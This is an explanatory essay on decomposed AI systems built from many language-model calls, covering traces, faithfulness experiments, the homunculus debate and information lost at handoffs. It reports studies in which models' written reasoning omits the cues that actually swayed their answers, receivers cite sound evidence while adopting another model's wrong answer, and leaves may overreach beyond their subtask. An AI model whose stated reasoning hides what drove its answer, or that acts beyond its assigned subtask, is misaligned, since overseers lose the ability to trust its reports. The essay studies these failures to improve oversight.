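# What stays unexplained when the smallest steps of a decomposed AI system are neural network calls

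## What is a leaf call, and what can be seen from outside it?

A decomposed AI system is a program that splits a task into subtasks, sends each one to a separate language model call, and combines the answers. People build such systems partly because one call often can't manage a very long or complicated task, and partly because they can read what passes between the calls. The splitting has to stop somewhere, and a call that the system splits no further is called a leaf, after the end points of a branching tree. A leaf's answer comes straight from a neural network.

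A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a word or a fragment of a word at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Large models have many billions of them. In a model call, a program sends the network a piece of text, called the prompt, and gets text back. The context is all the text available to the network while it writes, which includes the prompt, any documents or earlier messages sent with it, and the words already written. The network normally carries nothing over from one call to the next, so whatever goes into an answer comes from the context or from what training left in the parameters.

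Ordinary code joins the calls. In *Factored Cognition Primer*, Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) build a small system that answers questions about research papers, and try it on a paper about a trial that gave antibiotics to young children. The code cuts the paper into paragraphs and pastes each one into a fixed template to ask the model whether the paragraph answers the question, Yes or No. Each filled-in template is a separate call, which returns a probability for Yes. When the question was which population the trial studied, the opening paragraph scored about 0.02. The code then sorts the paragraphs by score, pastes the best three into a last prompt, and asks the model the original question. A programmer can read the code line by line and work out how it will cut, sort and paste any paper, but can't work out in the same way how the model turned the opening paragraph into 0.02.

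Some designers tightly restrict the code that joins the calls. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) routes all control flow through a few fixed operators, such as SPLIT, MAP and REDUCE, which are verified before a run starts. This prevents infinite loops, among other problems, but does not affect what the network does with the text inside each call.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is Ought's name for any arrangement in which many small and mostly independent tasks replace one long stretch of thinking. The idea is older than the models that now carry it out. By 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, was asking whether hard problems could be solved through many small contributions from helpers "who don't know the big picture". The project's web page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate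 up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. Every copy then gets a hundred helpers of its own, and so on. The question is what such a tree of helpers could work out and what it couldn't.

Ought planned to record people working in such narrow steps and then train machines to imitate them, as part of a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. By 2022 language models could take the helpers' places. Ought (2022) released a software library, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), for writing these programs, which it calls recipes, and for inspecting their runs. One recipe in the tutorial by Stuhlmüller and colleagues takes a depth setting. At depth 0 the model answers the question directly, so the whole system is a single leaf. When the question was what the food supplement creatine does for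 cognition, the answer at depth 0 was that it helps people with dementia. With one layer of subquestions, the answer was that the evidence is "mixed", and with two layers, that it is "inconclusive". These are single runs and don't establish what creatine does. The lowest subanswers behind the two more cautious answers all came from depth-0 calls, the same kind of call that produced the unqualified claim.

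Ought's case for readable recipes rests on a distinction between two ways of supervising a machine. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well, while under process supervision they check that each step is the right thing to do. Ought (2022) illustrated process supervision with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess without being told the rules, is the opposite case. It has three networks that look like separate components, one of them apparently a model of the game world. But training adjusted all three together to maximise reward, so the "world model" need not contain anything a person would recognise as one.

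People can read the plan of a decomposed system, as they could the telescope's, but its modules are neural networks. Ought grants in its essay that a neural network is always to some extent outcome-based, because training sets its inner workings by whatever makes the whole perform well. Ought therefore talks of limiting the amount of "black-box compute". EleutherAI, an open research group, ran into the same difficulty in early experiments with the language model GPT-3. When GPT-3 wrote out each intermediate step of an arithmetic expression nested three deep, accuracy rose from 1.6% to 17.2%. On harder word problems, writing out the steps did not help, and GPT-3 scored about the same as guessing among the five options. The researchers attributed this partly to worked examples that left many steps implicit, so that real computation still had to happen inside a single pass through the network.

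Decomposition has since become a common product feature. Coding agents, which are models that work in a loop and can search, edit files and run commands, hand parts of a job to subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context, receives one prompt from the main agent, and returns only its final message. Subagents can start other subagents. For bigger jobs the model writes a script to coordinate them, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of subagents in a single session. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply decomposition to inputs too long for any one context. The model writes code that calls models on slices of the text, and never takes in the whole text itself.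 A subagent that delegates nothing is a leaf, though it can be a large one, since it may read dozens of files before it reports.

### Two mountains

For a much smaller example, suppose someone asks, "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?" One model call splits the question into subquestions. In Ought's tutorial, the model is instructed to make each subquestion stand alone, so that a leaf can answer it without the original question. The rest of the run might look like this.

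| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | "In which state is Mount Tamalpais?" and a passage that places the peak in Marin County, California | California |
| Lookup | "In which state is Mount Diablo?" and a passage that places the peak in Contra Costa County, California | California |
| Comparison | The two answers | Yes, the same state |

The comparison can be another model call or, if both answers are just state names, one line of code. A handoff is a point where one call's output becomes another call's instructions or input. Here the subquestions pass from the splitting call to the lookups, and the two answers pass to the comparison.

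The trace is the readable record of a run, with its subtasks, messages and answers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) report that ICE records every prompt and its settings, every output, the intermediate values, and the source code of each function that ran. They contrast this "transparent intermediate state" with the "hidden latent state" of a model that answers in one go. When their system named the wrong placebo for a clinical trial, they could see from the trace whether one call had picked the wrong section of the paper or a later call had drawn the wrong answer from the right section. They then split the faulty step further or changed its prompt. The finished system described the placebo correctly in 65% of test cases, against 25% for a less decomposed version. To make this kind of repair, a developer has to know which call failed, but often doesn't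 need to know why.

In the mountain example, the trace shows the subquestions, the passages and the answers, but not how the network got from a passage to "California". The network may have taken the state from the passage. It may have recalled the location of a well-known peak from training, in which case the passage made no difference, or it may have guessed a likely state for an American mountain with a Spanish name. The trace would look the same in each case. It also doesn't show how the network would respond to inputs it never received. Jamaica, for example, also has a peak named Mount Diablo. If the second passage had described that one, a good leaf would have replied that it isn't in any American state, but the run above doesn't show whether this leaf would have done so.

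Residual opacity is what remains unknown about how a system reached its answer after someone has read the whole trace. It exists in the call that wrote the subquestions as well as in the lookups, because that call is a neural network too. Ought's essay notes that splitting a task is just another subtask. Some traces hold more than questions and answers. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a call that finishes a subproblem passes back only its answer, but its scratch work stays in the complete record. But the scratch work is also text that the network produced, and it may not describe how the answer was actually reached.

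### Four senses of "small"

A leaf can be small in its task, in the inputs that can reach it, in the outputs it can give, or in its number of parameters, and it can easily be small in one of these ways without being small in the others. So a leaf as modest as "In which state is Mount Diablo?" is not necessarily easy to understand.

A task is narrow when the instructions require little, such as the name of a state. The set of inputs is narrow when only certain texts can reach the leaf, such as a fixed sentence with one of two hundred mountain names filled in. The Yes-or-No calls in Ought's tutorial clearly have narrow outputs. Claude Code can restrict outputs more loosely. According to Anthropic's documentation, a script can attach a schema to a subagent call, and the call fails if the output still does not match the required shape after five attempts. A schema constrains form more than content,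 and a text field inside it may allow any sentence.

People usually call a model small when it has few parameters. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the top level of their system and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. They also trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to work in this recursive way. It has eight billion parameters, compared with 480 billion in the largest open model in their experiments, but that is still far more than anyone could read through. A model of that size can also accept and write any text, as larger models can.

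When a short question is put to a frontier model (one of the most capable available), only the task is narrow. The network that names the state can also draft a contract or look for flaws in software. It could receive any text in place of the passage and could produce any text in response.

The four kinds of smallness are useful for different things. A person can often judge the answer to a narrow task at a glance. If there are few enough possible inputs, someone can try them all. If only a few outputs are permitted, code can reject anything else. A low parameter count mostly helps researchers who want to study how the network works internally.

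### Trust and understanding

Trusting a leaf means having good reason to expect correct answers on the inputs it will receive. If we tested a leaf on every possible input and it always answered correctly, we would have an excellent reason to trust it, but we still wouldn't know how it works. We understand a leaf when we know how it gets from input to answer well enough to predict its output on an untried input.

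A leaf's reliability and our understanding of it can exist separately. If a lookup leaf had placed ten thousand mountains in the correct state, most people would reasonably trust it with the next one without knowing how it works. Anyone can completely understand a line of code that returns the first state named in the passage, but it will be wrong about a peak in Nevada whose description opens with the view into California.

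Ought hoped for trust that comes from reasoning about the steps. That works for the recipe, since people can read it, but a leaf has no readable steps inside it, so trust in a leaf has to rest mostly on its track record. How much a track record is worth depends on which faults can go unnoticed, and three matter most here. The first is misreading, where a leaf carries out a different task from the one in its specification, the text describing its subtask. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that some subagents did this when their instructions were short and vague. The second is ignoring the input, where the passage has no effect on the answer. A leaf with this fault would place Mount Diablo in California even if the passage were about Jamaica. The third is overreach, where a leaf does work, passes on information or takes actions beyond its subtask. For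 instance, a leaf that has to place Mount Tamalpais might add that Mount Diablo is in California as well.

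## How much does the visible structure explain?

The trace of the mountain question shows "California" twice, then "Yes, the same state", and readers will probably feel that it explains the answer. It does only if the network worked roughly as the trace suggests. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how a model reached its answer. Supporters of decomposition argue from three premises that splitting a question makes the written reasoning more faithful.

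One premise is that simple subquestions leave less room for unseen reasoning. "In which state is Mount Diablo?" takes fewer steps to answer than the question about both mountains. Another is that giving a leaf only its own subtask, without the original question, keeps out cues that might bias the answer. If the person asking had added "I'm fairly sure they're in different states", the remark could not have influenced a lookup leaf that never received it. The argument also requires the final call to depend on the stated subanswers. If one lookup had returned Nevada, the comparison should have returned No.

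### An experiment on an early Claude model

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using one Anthropic model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, such as whether two bands have the same number of members. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

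The researchers compared three methods. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step in a single call and then picks an answer. Chain-of-thought decomposition also keeps everything in one context, but the model must write its reasoning as subquestions and subanswers. In factored decomposition, one call writes the subquestions and separate calls answer them in isolated contexts. The model then updates its list of subquestions using the answers, and repeats the process until it has enough information to answer. A final call receives the original question and all the subquestions and subanswers, and chooses an answer.

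| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Decomposition in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change when every example answer is "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
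| Average accuracy change under the two cues (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning of its own. With separate contexts, the model therefore kept about a third of the gain from chain of thought.

In the shortening test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model to answer immediately. The score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach the answer it gives with the full reasoning. In the corruption test, they had the same model, in a different context, put a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer no matter how bad the reasoning is, it probably didn't get the answer from the reasoning.

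The other rows instead measure how much accuracy fell when the researchers planted a cue in the prompt. One cue was making "A" the right answer to every worked example, and the other was a remark from the user that they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. The model never mentioned either cue in the reasoning the researchers examined, so whenever a cue changed an answer, the written reasoning left out part of the cause. Nearly all of the average effect came from the user's remark, and the researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain in accuracy to noise.

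The first two methods both use one context, so they differ mainly in the format of the reasoning. The subquestion format alone tripled the share of answers that changed when a step was corrupted. But it hardly altered the shortening score, and it made the model more likely to go along with the user's wrong suggestion. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the damage done by that suggestion from 29.1 points to 9.2. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for isolating subquestions than for the idea that smaller questions are more transparent in themselves.

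The 33.6% corruption figure probably understates how often the final call relied on the subanswers, because some of the planted mistakes must have left the right answer unchanged. In one sample run, the question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the subanswers were 1996 and 2004. If the planted mistake had changed 1996 to 1999, the right answer would still have been Yes.

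All of these tests change text in the prompt and observe the answer, without looking inside the network. They can show that the final call depends on the sentence "The Shins were formed in 1996", but not how the leaf arrived at 1996. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct access to the model's real reasoning, and that a better view of its internal computation could change their conclusions. They also noticed that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one of the choices, and that the final call could still pick the right one. In those runs, the trace doesn't contain whatever determined the choice. Some later studies do look inside the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) pairs corrupted steps with an analysis of the model's internal states, to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial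 change in output.

### The premises on newer models

Claude 1.3 is many generations old, and the 2023 experiment covered only one model. Work from 2026 bears on each premise separately.

The evidence that most challenges the claim about simple subquestions comes from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which tested whether the individual steps in 16 frontier models' written reasoning were necessary to the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. The share was higher in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The tests used single calls, and the tasks were fairly easy (judging whether a text is positive or negative, and school-level word problems), so the models may not have needed the steps. But decomposition is meant to produce easy questions, which require less reasoning,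 and a leaf can do all of that reasoning without writing any down.

Breaking a question into smaller ones also doesn't supply a fact that a leaf lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports this, but finds that decomposition does help models answer "I don't know". When that answer appears beside a subquestion in the trace, it shows the reader where the system lacked knowledge.

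The case for isolation still looks good, mainly because the problem it addresses persists. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that biasing remarks swayed every model it tested, including large ones, and that remarks framed as an expert's claim had more effect than a user's opinion. Written reasoning usually reduced the effect, but in some cases the remark swayed a model only when it reasoned before answering. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) uses isolation for checking work. The reviewer, in a fresh session, sees only the finished product and isn't told that the same model produced it. Isolation may also help prevent repeated mistakes, since *Contextual Drag* (2026) raises the possibility that a wrong draft left in the context could pull a model towards similar errors even after the model has correctly rejected it.

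However, isolation protects only the calls that don't see the original question. In factored decomposition, the call that writes the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer both see it, so a cue attached to the question can reach either of them. A splitting call influenced by the remark about different states might ask, "Which state other than California is Mount Diablo in?", and the leaf would then receive the bias in its instructions. The 9.2-point drop that remained in the 2023 experiment could have come from the splitting, the final answer or both, and the published averages don't separate them.

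*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the final call depends on what it receives. One model writes a draft answer, and a second model receives that message together with its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database schema. The researchers kept the evidence fixed and hid the message, showed it as written, or reversed its conclusion. They used five benchmarks and five receiving models. In all 11 combinations where they tried a reversal, corrupting a correct conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it.

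A receiver also uses messages that it would do better to ignore. Gong and colleagues counted 2,667 cases in which a receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence. In 297 of them (11.1%), the receiver switched to a wrong answer after seeing the message, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. The researchers examined 82 such switches, and in 77 the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the message. Receivers rarely went from right to wrong on a second attempt without the message. Explicitly telling them to put the evidence first did not reduce these switches.

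In one example, the receiver cites the correct evidence but adopts the other model's wrong answer, so someone reading the trace would see a sound citation that isn't the source of the conclusion. The premise therefore holds up on newer models, but it explains less than it seems to. If we know that a final call tends to follow the messages it receives, we can often guess where its answer came from. We still can't say why it followed the message when the passage it was given supported a different answer.

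### Readable parts and readable wholes

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that researchers could understand every leaf and still not understand the system. He gives the example of a person who knows how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, how a compiler turns Python into instructions for that processor, and how to write and train a neural network in Python. That person understands every piece and how the pieces connect, but still has little idea of what goes on in the trained network. On this view, the more small pieces a plan relies on, the more of the difficulty lies in getting from understanding the pieces to understanding the whole.

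Ivan Vendrov replied that no supporter of factored cognition would deny any of this. He said they claim that people can choose to combine readable pieces in a way that keeps the whole readable, and that engineers do so all the time. His examples were chip factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations involving millions of people. He saw the remaining work as more engineering than research, and thought the real trouble was that unreadable systems of the same power might be much easier to build. Another participant doubted that anyone understands such large systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

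The examples don't all support the same conclusion. A maintainer can find out what a part of the Linux kernel does by reading the file, but a general can't read a soldier's mind. Armies manage because training makes soldiers fairly predictable and orders and reports have fixed forms, so commanders seldom need to know what anyone was thinking. The code of a decomposed system resembles the kernel, while its leaves are more like the soldiers. Whether Vendrov's optimism applies to the leaves seems to depend on how reliable they are and how much is lost in the messages between them. The two sides disagree sharply about messages. Wentworth regards natural language as an obviously leaky way to connect parts, and gives the example of clients who can't explain to a seller what they want.

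Wentworth makes a separate argument about labels in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a well-known kind of diagram. In the diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. It is easy to understand, but the mathematics never uses the labels. The same structure could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep, and replacing every label with a random string would not change the calculations. To know that a node stands for a sprinkler, someone has to check how it relates to sprinklers in the world, and they would have to do the same kind of checking for a neuron in a network.

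Traces are full of labels like these. In a step named "Lookup", the leaf may have recalled the state from training instead of looking it up. The wording of a subquestion affects the network's output because it goes into the prompt. The name a programmer gives the function around the call usually has no effect, but it looks much the same in the trace. One commenter thought Wentworth's title was too strong, arguing that a model with five unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to understand than one with 5,000. That argument partly supports decomposition, since a person can check a recipe with three steps far more easily than one with three thousand, but each step still calls a network with billions of parameters.

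### Smaller minds inside a mind

Philosophers of mind ran into a similar difficulty decades before language models. If we explain how people see by imagining a little man in the head, a homunculus, who looks at the picture on the retina, we still have to explain how the little man sees. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1974) drew the general lesson that psychology "must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence".

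Homunculi can still be useful in an explanation if those at each level are less intelligent than those above. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) describes how an AI programmer of that period would try to make a computer understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the job among subsystems that evaluate, remember or supervise, and speaks of them as if they were clever little people. The programmer then replaces each with a team of less clever ones, and repeats this until the smallest need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. The intelligence assumed at the upper levels has then been explained. Dennett thought a running program proved this, since a computer cannot run a step that the programmer has only described in hopeful terms.

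A factored-cognition recipe begins the same way but stops while its smallest parts are still intelligent. In the creatine example from Ought's tutorial, the model that answers the leaf questions is the same one that can answer the entire question by itself at depth 0. The questions get easier further down, but the homunculi answering them are just as capable. A successful run therefore no longer proves that the intelligence has been explained, because a program can run with "work out the answer" as one of its steps and the model will return some output for it.

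A neural network consists of multiplications and additions, which need no intelligence, so Dennett's dull functionaries are present even inside a leaf. This shows that nothing about a leaf is beyond mechanism, and Dennett claimed little more than that for successful programs in general. But Dennett's programmer could also point to a series of levels, each a bit simpler than the one above. Nobody wrote such levels between "name the state this mountain is in" and the billions of multiplications. Training produced whatever is there, and researchers have to discover it.

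The functionaries at the bottom can also be less simple than they look. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett still calls the old account basically right, but concludes that it stopped the series at least one step too early. He had treated brain cells as obedient little adders, but came to think that they compete with one another for energy and influence.

Other philosophers find Dennett's condition too strict. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, distinguishes explaining a particular action from explaining the ability behind it. If surgeons opened someone's head and found a panel of intelligent little people at the controls, the discovery would help explain why this person had just avoided walking into a wall, but not what seeing is. The same distinction applies to decomposed systems. The trace can explain that this run ended in "Yes, the same state" because both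 lookups returned California, but not how a network places a mountain in a state.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, goes further and argues that nothing is wrong with finding the same ability in the whole and in its parts. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and learning this is informative. Figdor considers an explanation that repeats an ability informative but incomplete until we have an independent account of that ability. Physicists have equations for rotation that apply to planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei alike, so they can say that a rotating thing has rotating parts without leaving rotation unexplained. Figdor thinks that mathematical models of abilities such as decision-making now play the same role in psychology. Nobody has a comparable account of what a large model does when it answers a lookup question, so an explanation that ends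 in a leaf remains incomplete at that leaf.

### Giving one leaf the whole question

A rough way to estimate how much the structure contributes is to give the whole original question to the leaf model in a single call and compare its answers with the full system's. If the leaf model does as well alone, the final call could have produced the answers by itself, and the trace may not show where they came from. If it does much worse, something about the decomposition improved the answers.

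A comparison between a multi-agent system and a single agent is fair only if both get about the same amount of computation. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but it used roughly 15 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites this figure and includes a comparison at matched token use on sales-tax cases, to test whether any gain comes from having several agents or just from a larger token budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave five multi-agent designs and a single call the same limits on thinking tokens, which a model spends on intermediate reasoning. With a limit of 1,000, the single call answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, against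 37.9% for a design in which a planner splits the question among a sequence of workers. The single call was the best or statistically level with the best at every budget except the smallest, where no system reasoned usefully. Some designs nearly caught up at 10,000 tokens.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Agents make their messages out of the context that a single call would have in full, so the messages can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*), where *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything available to the single call, *M* is the messages between agents, and *I* measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. An ideal reader of the full context will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Tran and Kiela point out that real networks aren't ideal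 readers. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the design with a planner and workers did clearly better than the single call.

A single call can fail on a long task even without any such sabotage. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustration, an agent with a fresh context fails at about 1% of steps. For an agent that carries the whole history, the failure rate per step rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Splitting the task helps once it avoids more of these errors than the handoffs add. Anchan and Sen then measured both effects in a real model and predicted that splitting would start to do better at ten transactions. The split system did do better at 20, 50 and 100, but they tested nothing shorter than 20, so the predicted crossover point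 remains untested.

A good leaf will usually answer a question as short as the one about two mountains equally well on its own, so we should be slow to conclude that the answer came from the steps in the trace. With a ledger of a hundred transactions, we have better reason to think that splitting the task helped.

Two systems with equal scores can still differ widely in which questions they get right. Tran and Kiela looked at 1,175 questions that both a single call and the planner-and-workers design had attempted, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were right on 265, the single call alone on 124, and the split system alone on 72. More than a fifth of the split system's correct answers were therefore to questions that the single call had missed. It's better to compare the two question by question than by their averages, and to repeat the runs, since some of the differences may be due to chance.

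A leaf that can answer a question alone may still have used the subanswers, so the comparison can't prove that the system ignored them. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little we can learn about this from an overall score. In the study, copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered medical exam questions independently. Each copy then got a chance to revise its answer, either with a message containing another copy's full reasoning or with no message. Estimated accuracy was almost the same, at 70.9% with the message and 70.3% without, but the message had a very large effect on what the model did with its first answer.

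| Situation before revision | Right after revision, no message | Right after revision, with the other copy's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, other copy right | 6.9% | 80.2% |
| Own answer right, other copy wrong | 98.3% | 42.2% |

The corrections and the new errors largely cancelled out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) similarly concluded that opposing effects can leave overall performance unchanged in systems whose agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text.

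Even when the full system clearly wins, the gain may come from the extra calls or the shorter contexts rather than from the particular subquestions that a reader finds convincing. Li and colleagues included revision without a message so that they could subtract the benefit of a second attempt. A system can also need to split the task while each leaf still does a large piece of work that nobody sees. To find out whether a particular subanswer mattered, someone has to change it and run the final call again.

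## Does the leaf understand what it has been asked to do?

A leaf in an isolated context has only its specification to go by, and in most agent systems another model has just written that specification in ordinary language. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI assistants, treats the use of ordinary language as both a strength and a risk. The sender can describe any task to any subagent in a few sentences, but no fixed contract guards against a bad description.

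Suppose the splitting call in the mountain example had produced the questions "Where is Mount Tamalpais?" and "Where is Mount Diablo?". From the same passages, the leaves could reasonably return "Marin County" and "Contra Costa County". A final call that receives only these two answers and must determine whether they are the same place will return No. Every call has met its specification, but the system's answer is wrong because the splitting call dropped the word "state" from the original question.

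Stating the purpose would probably have prevented this, since a leaf told that its answer will be used to compare states will name a state. Specifications can fail in other ways. The question "In which state is the other peak?" refers to a peak identified only in the sender's context. If the user wants an answer based only on the supplied passages but the splitting call omits that condition, a leaf may answer from memory. Code that compares the two answers will treat "California" and "CA" as different unless someone specified the format in advance.

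### Omission or misreading

When a leaf does the wrong task, either its specification left something out or the leaf misread it. One way to tell is to ask whether a careful person with only the specification could have made the same mistake. Such a person could easily have answered "Marin County" too, so the fault there lies with the splitting call. An omission is visible in the trace, because a reader can compare the specification with the original request, but a misreading happens inside the network, and the answer may be the only sign of it.

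In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes for a fault they could count. In their benchmark, a model called the orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then directs the building of an AI agent for that customer's business. It hands the programming to a coding sub-agent, which doesn't see the interview or the orchestrator's instructions. Those instructions give the exact names of the fields in which the finished program will receive documents, such as "file_data". A sub-agent that isn't told these names can only guess them.

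In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name but did not pass it on. All 29 came from the three tasks with attached documents, which account for 126 builds. In one of the 29, the coding sub-agent wrote a program that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so it never read the contract it was supposed to review. On the contract-review task, builds with this fault scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others.

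Another 25 builds failed because the finished program returned the wrong fields. In six of these, the coding sub-agent had received the information and still made a mistake. In the other 19, the orchestrator had never asked the customer which fields were needed, so the failure began before the sub-agent read anything. Failures this early were also less common with stronger models. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed on the "file_data" name in all 18 of their builds with attachments, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. Field names are easy to search for, but orchestrators also drop business rules and customers' answers, and Srivastava and colleagues could not measure most of these losses.

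### What a handoff costs

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a system loses when each call sees only the previous call's message. The paper uses short pipelines for mathematics problems, each a fixed sequence of calls. In the main pipeline, the first of four calls reads the problem and lists the quantities and the question. The second writes down the arithmetic to do, and the last two turn that into a final answer.

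Bu and colleagues ran each pipeline in two ways. In one, every call after the first received only the message before it. In the other, they re-grounded every call by pasting the original problem next to the message. The model, the calls, their instructions and the limit on output length stayed the same. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax. They tested 21 open-weight models, from 1 billion to 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard, which contains altered school word problems, and MATH-500, which contains harder problems, largely from competitions.

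The biggest loss in the main set of tests was for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems when each call received only the last message (the isolated pipeline), 55.5% when every call also received the original problem (re-grounding), and 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. The loss was statistically clear for 17 of the 20 models that could run the main pipeline under the same output limit on MATH-500, and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. Where a single call beat the isolated pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding typically recovered about 63% of the gap.

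Re-grounding also makes the prompts longer, and a longer prompt might help by itself. To check this, the researchers pasted in a version of the problem that kept the layout but replaced nearly every word with a blank. On GSM-Hard, the three models they tested this way scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than with no repair. Showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. This makes sense because one missing clause is often enough to make a word problem unsolvable.

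Accuracy also fell when Radhakrishnan and colleagues moved subquestions into separate contexts, but this also changed the number of calls. Bu and colleagues kept the calls fixed, so they can attribute the loss to the information each call received.

### Which words get lost

The size of the loss depended heavily on what calls were instructed to pass on. Pipelines lost 15.2 points on average when calls had to condense the problem into "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and 3.9 when calls had to restate it more fully.

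Consider this problem: "Anna has 13 coins, which is three fewer than twice as many as Ben has. How many does Ben have?" A condensed message might list 13 coins, the number three, and the question of how many coins Ben has. The answer is eight, but it can't be worked out from that list. The sender has followed its instructions, and so has the next call if it answers as well as it can from what it received. The omission was in the instructions a person wrote for the sender.

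In the pipelines behind those two averages, the calls that condensed content also wrote lists, and the calls that preserved it wrote prose. The researchers therefore varied content and form separately in a three-call pipeline. The table shows how many points of accuracy gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500.

| What the sender passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and the relationships between quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
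| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Telling the list-writing call to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same instruction reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. When the researchers rewrote the three-call pipeline's instructions without mathematical vocabulary, much of its loss on MATH-500 also disappeared, but the same change didn't help the four-call pipeline.

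The receiver's instructions also matter. Some receivers had to output only an arithmetic expression, while others could reason step by step first. The restricted receivers lost more on 10 of 11 models. On MATH-500, the sender's instructions had the larger effect for most of the older models, but for the newer gemma-4-12B the receiver's instructions made a difference of 14.3 points and the sender's only 1.3.

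### Where to put the problem back

Bu and colleagues tested which single call to re-ground, meaning to show the original problem again, in a pipeline whose first handoff preserved the problem and whose second condensed it. Re-grounding the call after the condensing handoff worked better than re-grounding the call before it, on all seven models and both collections, even though the later call depends on the earlier one. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, it recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that re-grounding every call recovered. Re-grounding the earlier call made results slightly worse than no repair on all seven models on MATH-500, and on three of the seven on GSM-Hard. The earlier call already had a good restatement of the problem, and its instructions still made it discard most of the problem's content.

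The researchers also tried to predict from the instructions alone which call would lose accuracy. Their rule was that a receiver allowed to output only an expression loses accuracy after a condensing handoff, while one free to reason does not. They sealed seven predictions before running two new pipelines. A simpler rival rule, based only on the handoff, gave different predictions in four of the seven cases. In those four, three of the researchers' predictions failed and the fourth could not be scored. In one of the new pipelines, re-grounding the call that was free to reason recovered 46.0 points for gemma-3-12B, while re-grounding the restricted call recovered only 9.0.

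The rule relied only on plain text that anyone could read, but two careful readings of that text led to opposite predictions. Reading the instructions can suggest where to start, but to find out where a pipeline loses information, a builder has to re-ground its calls one at a time and measure the results.

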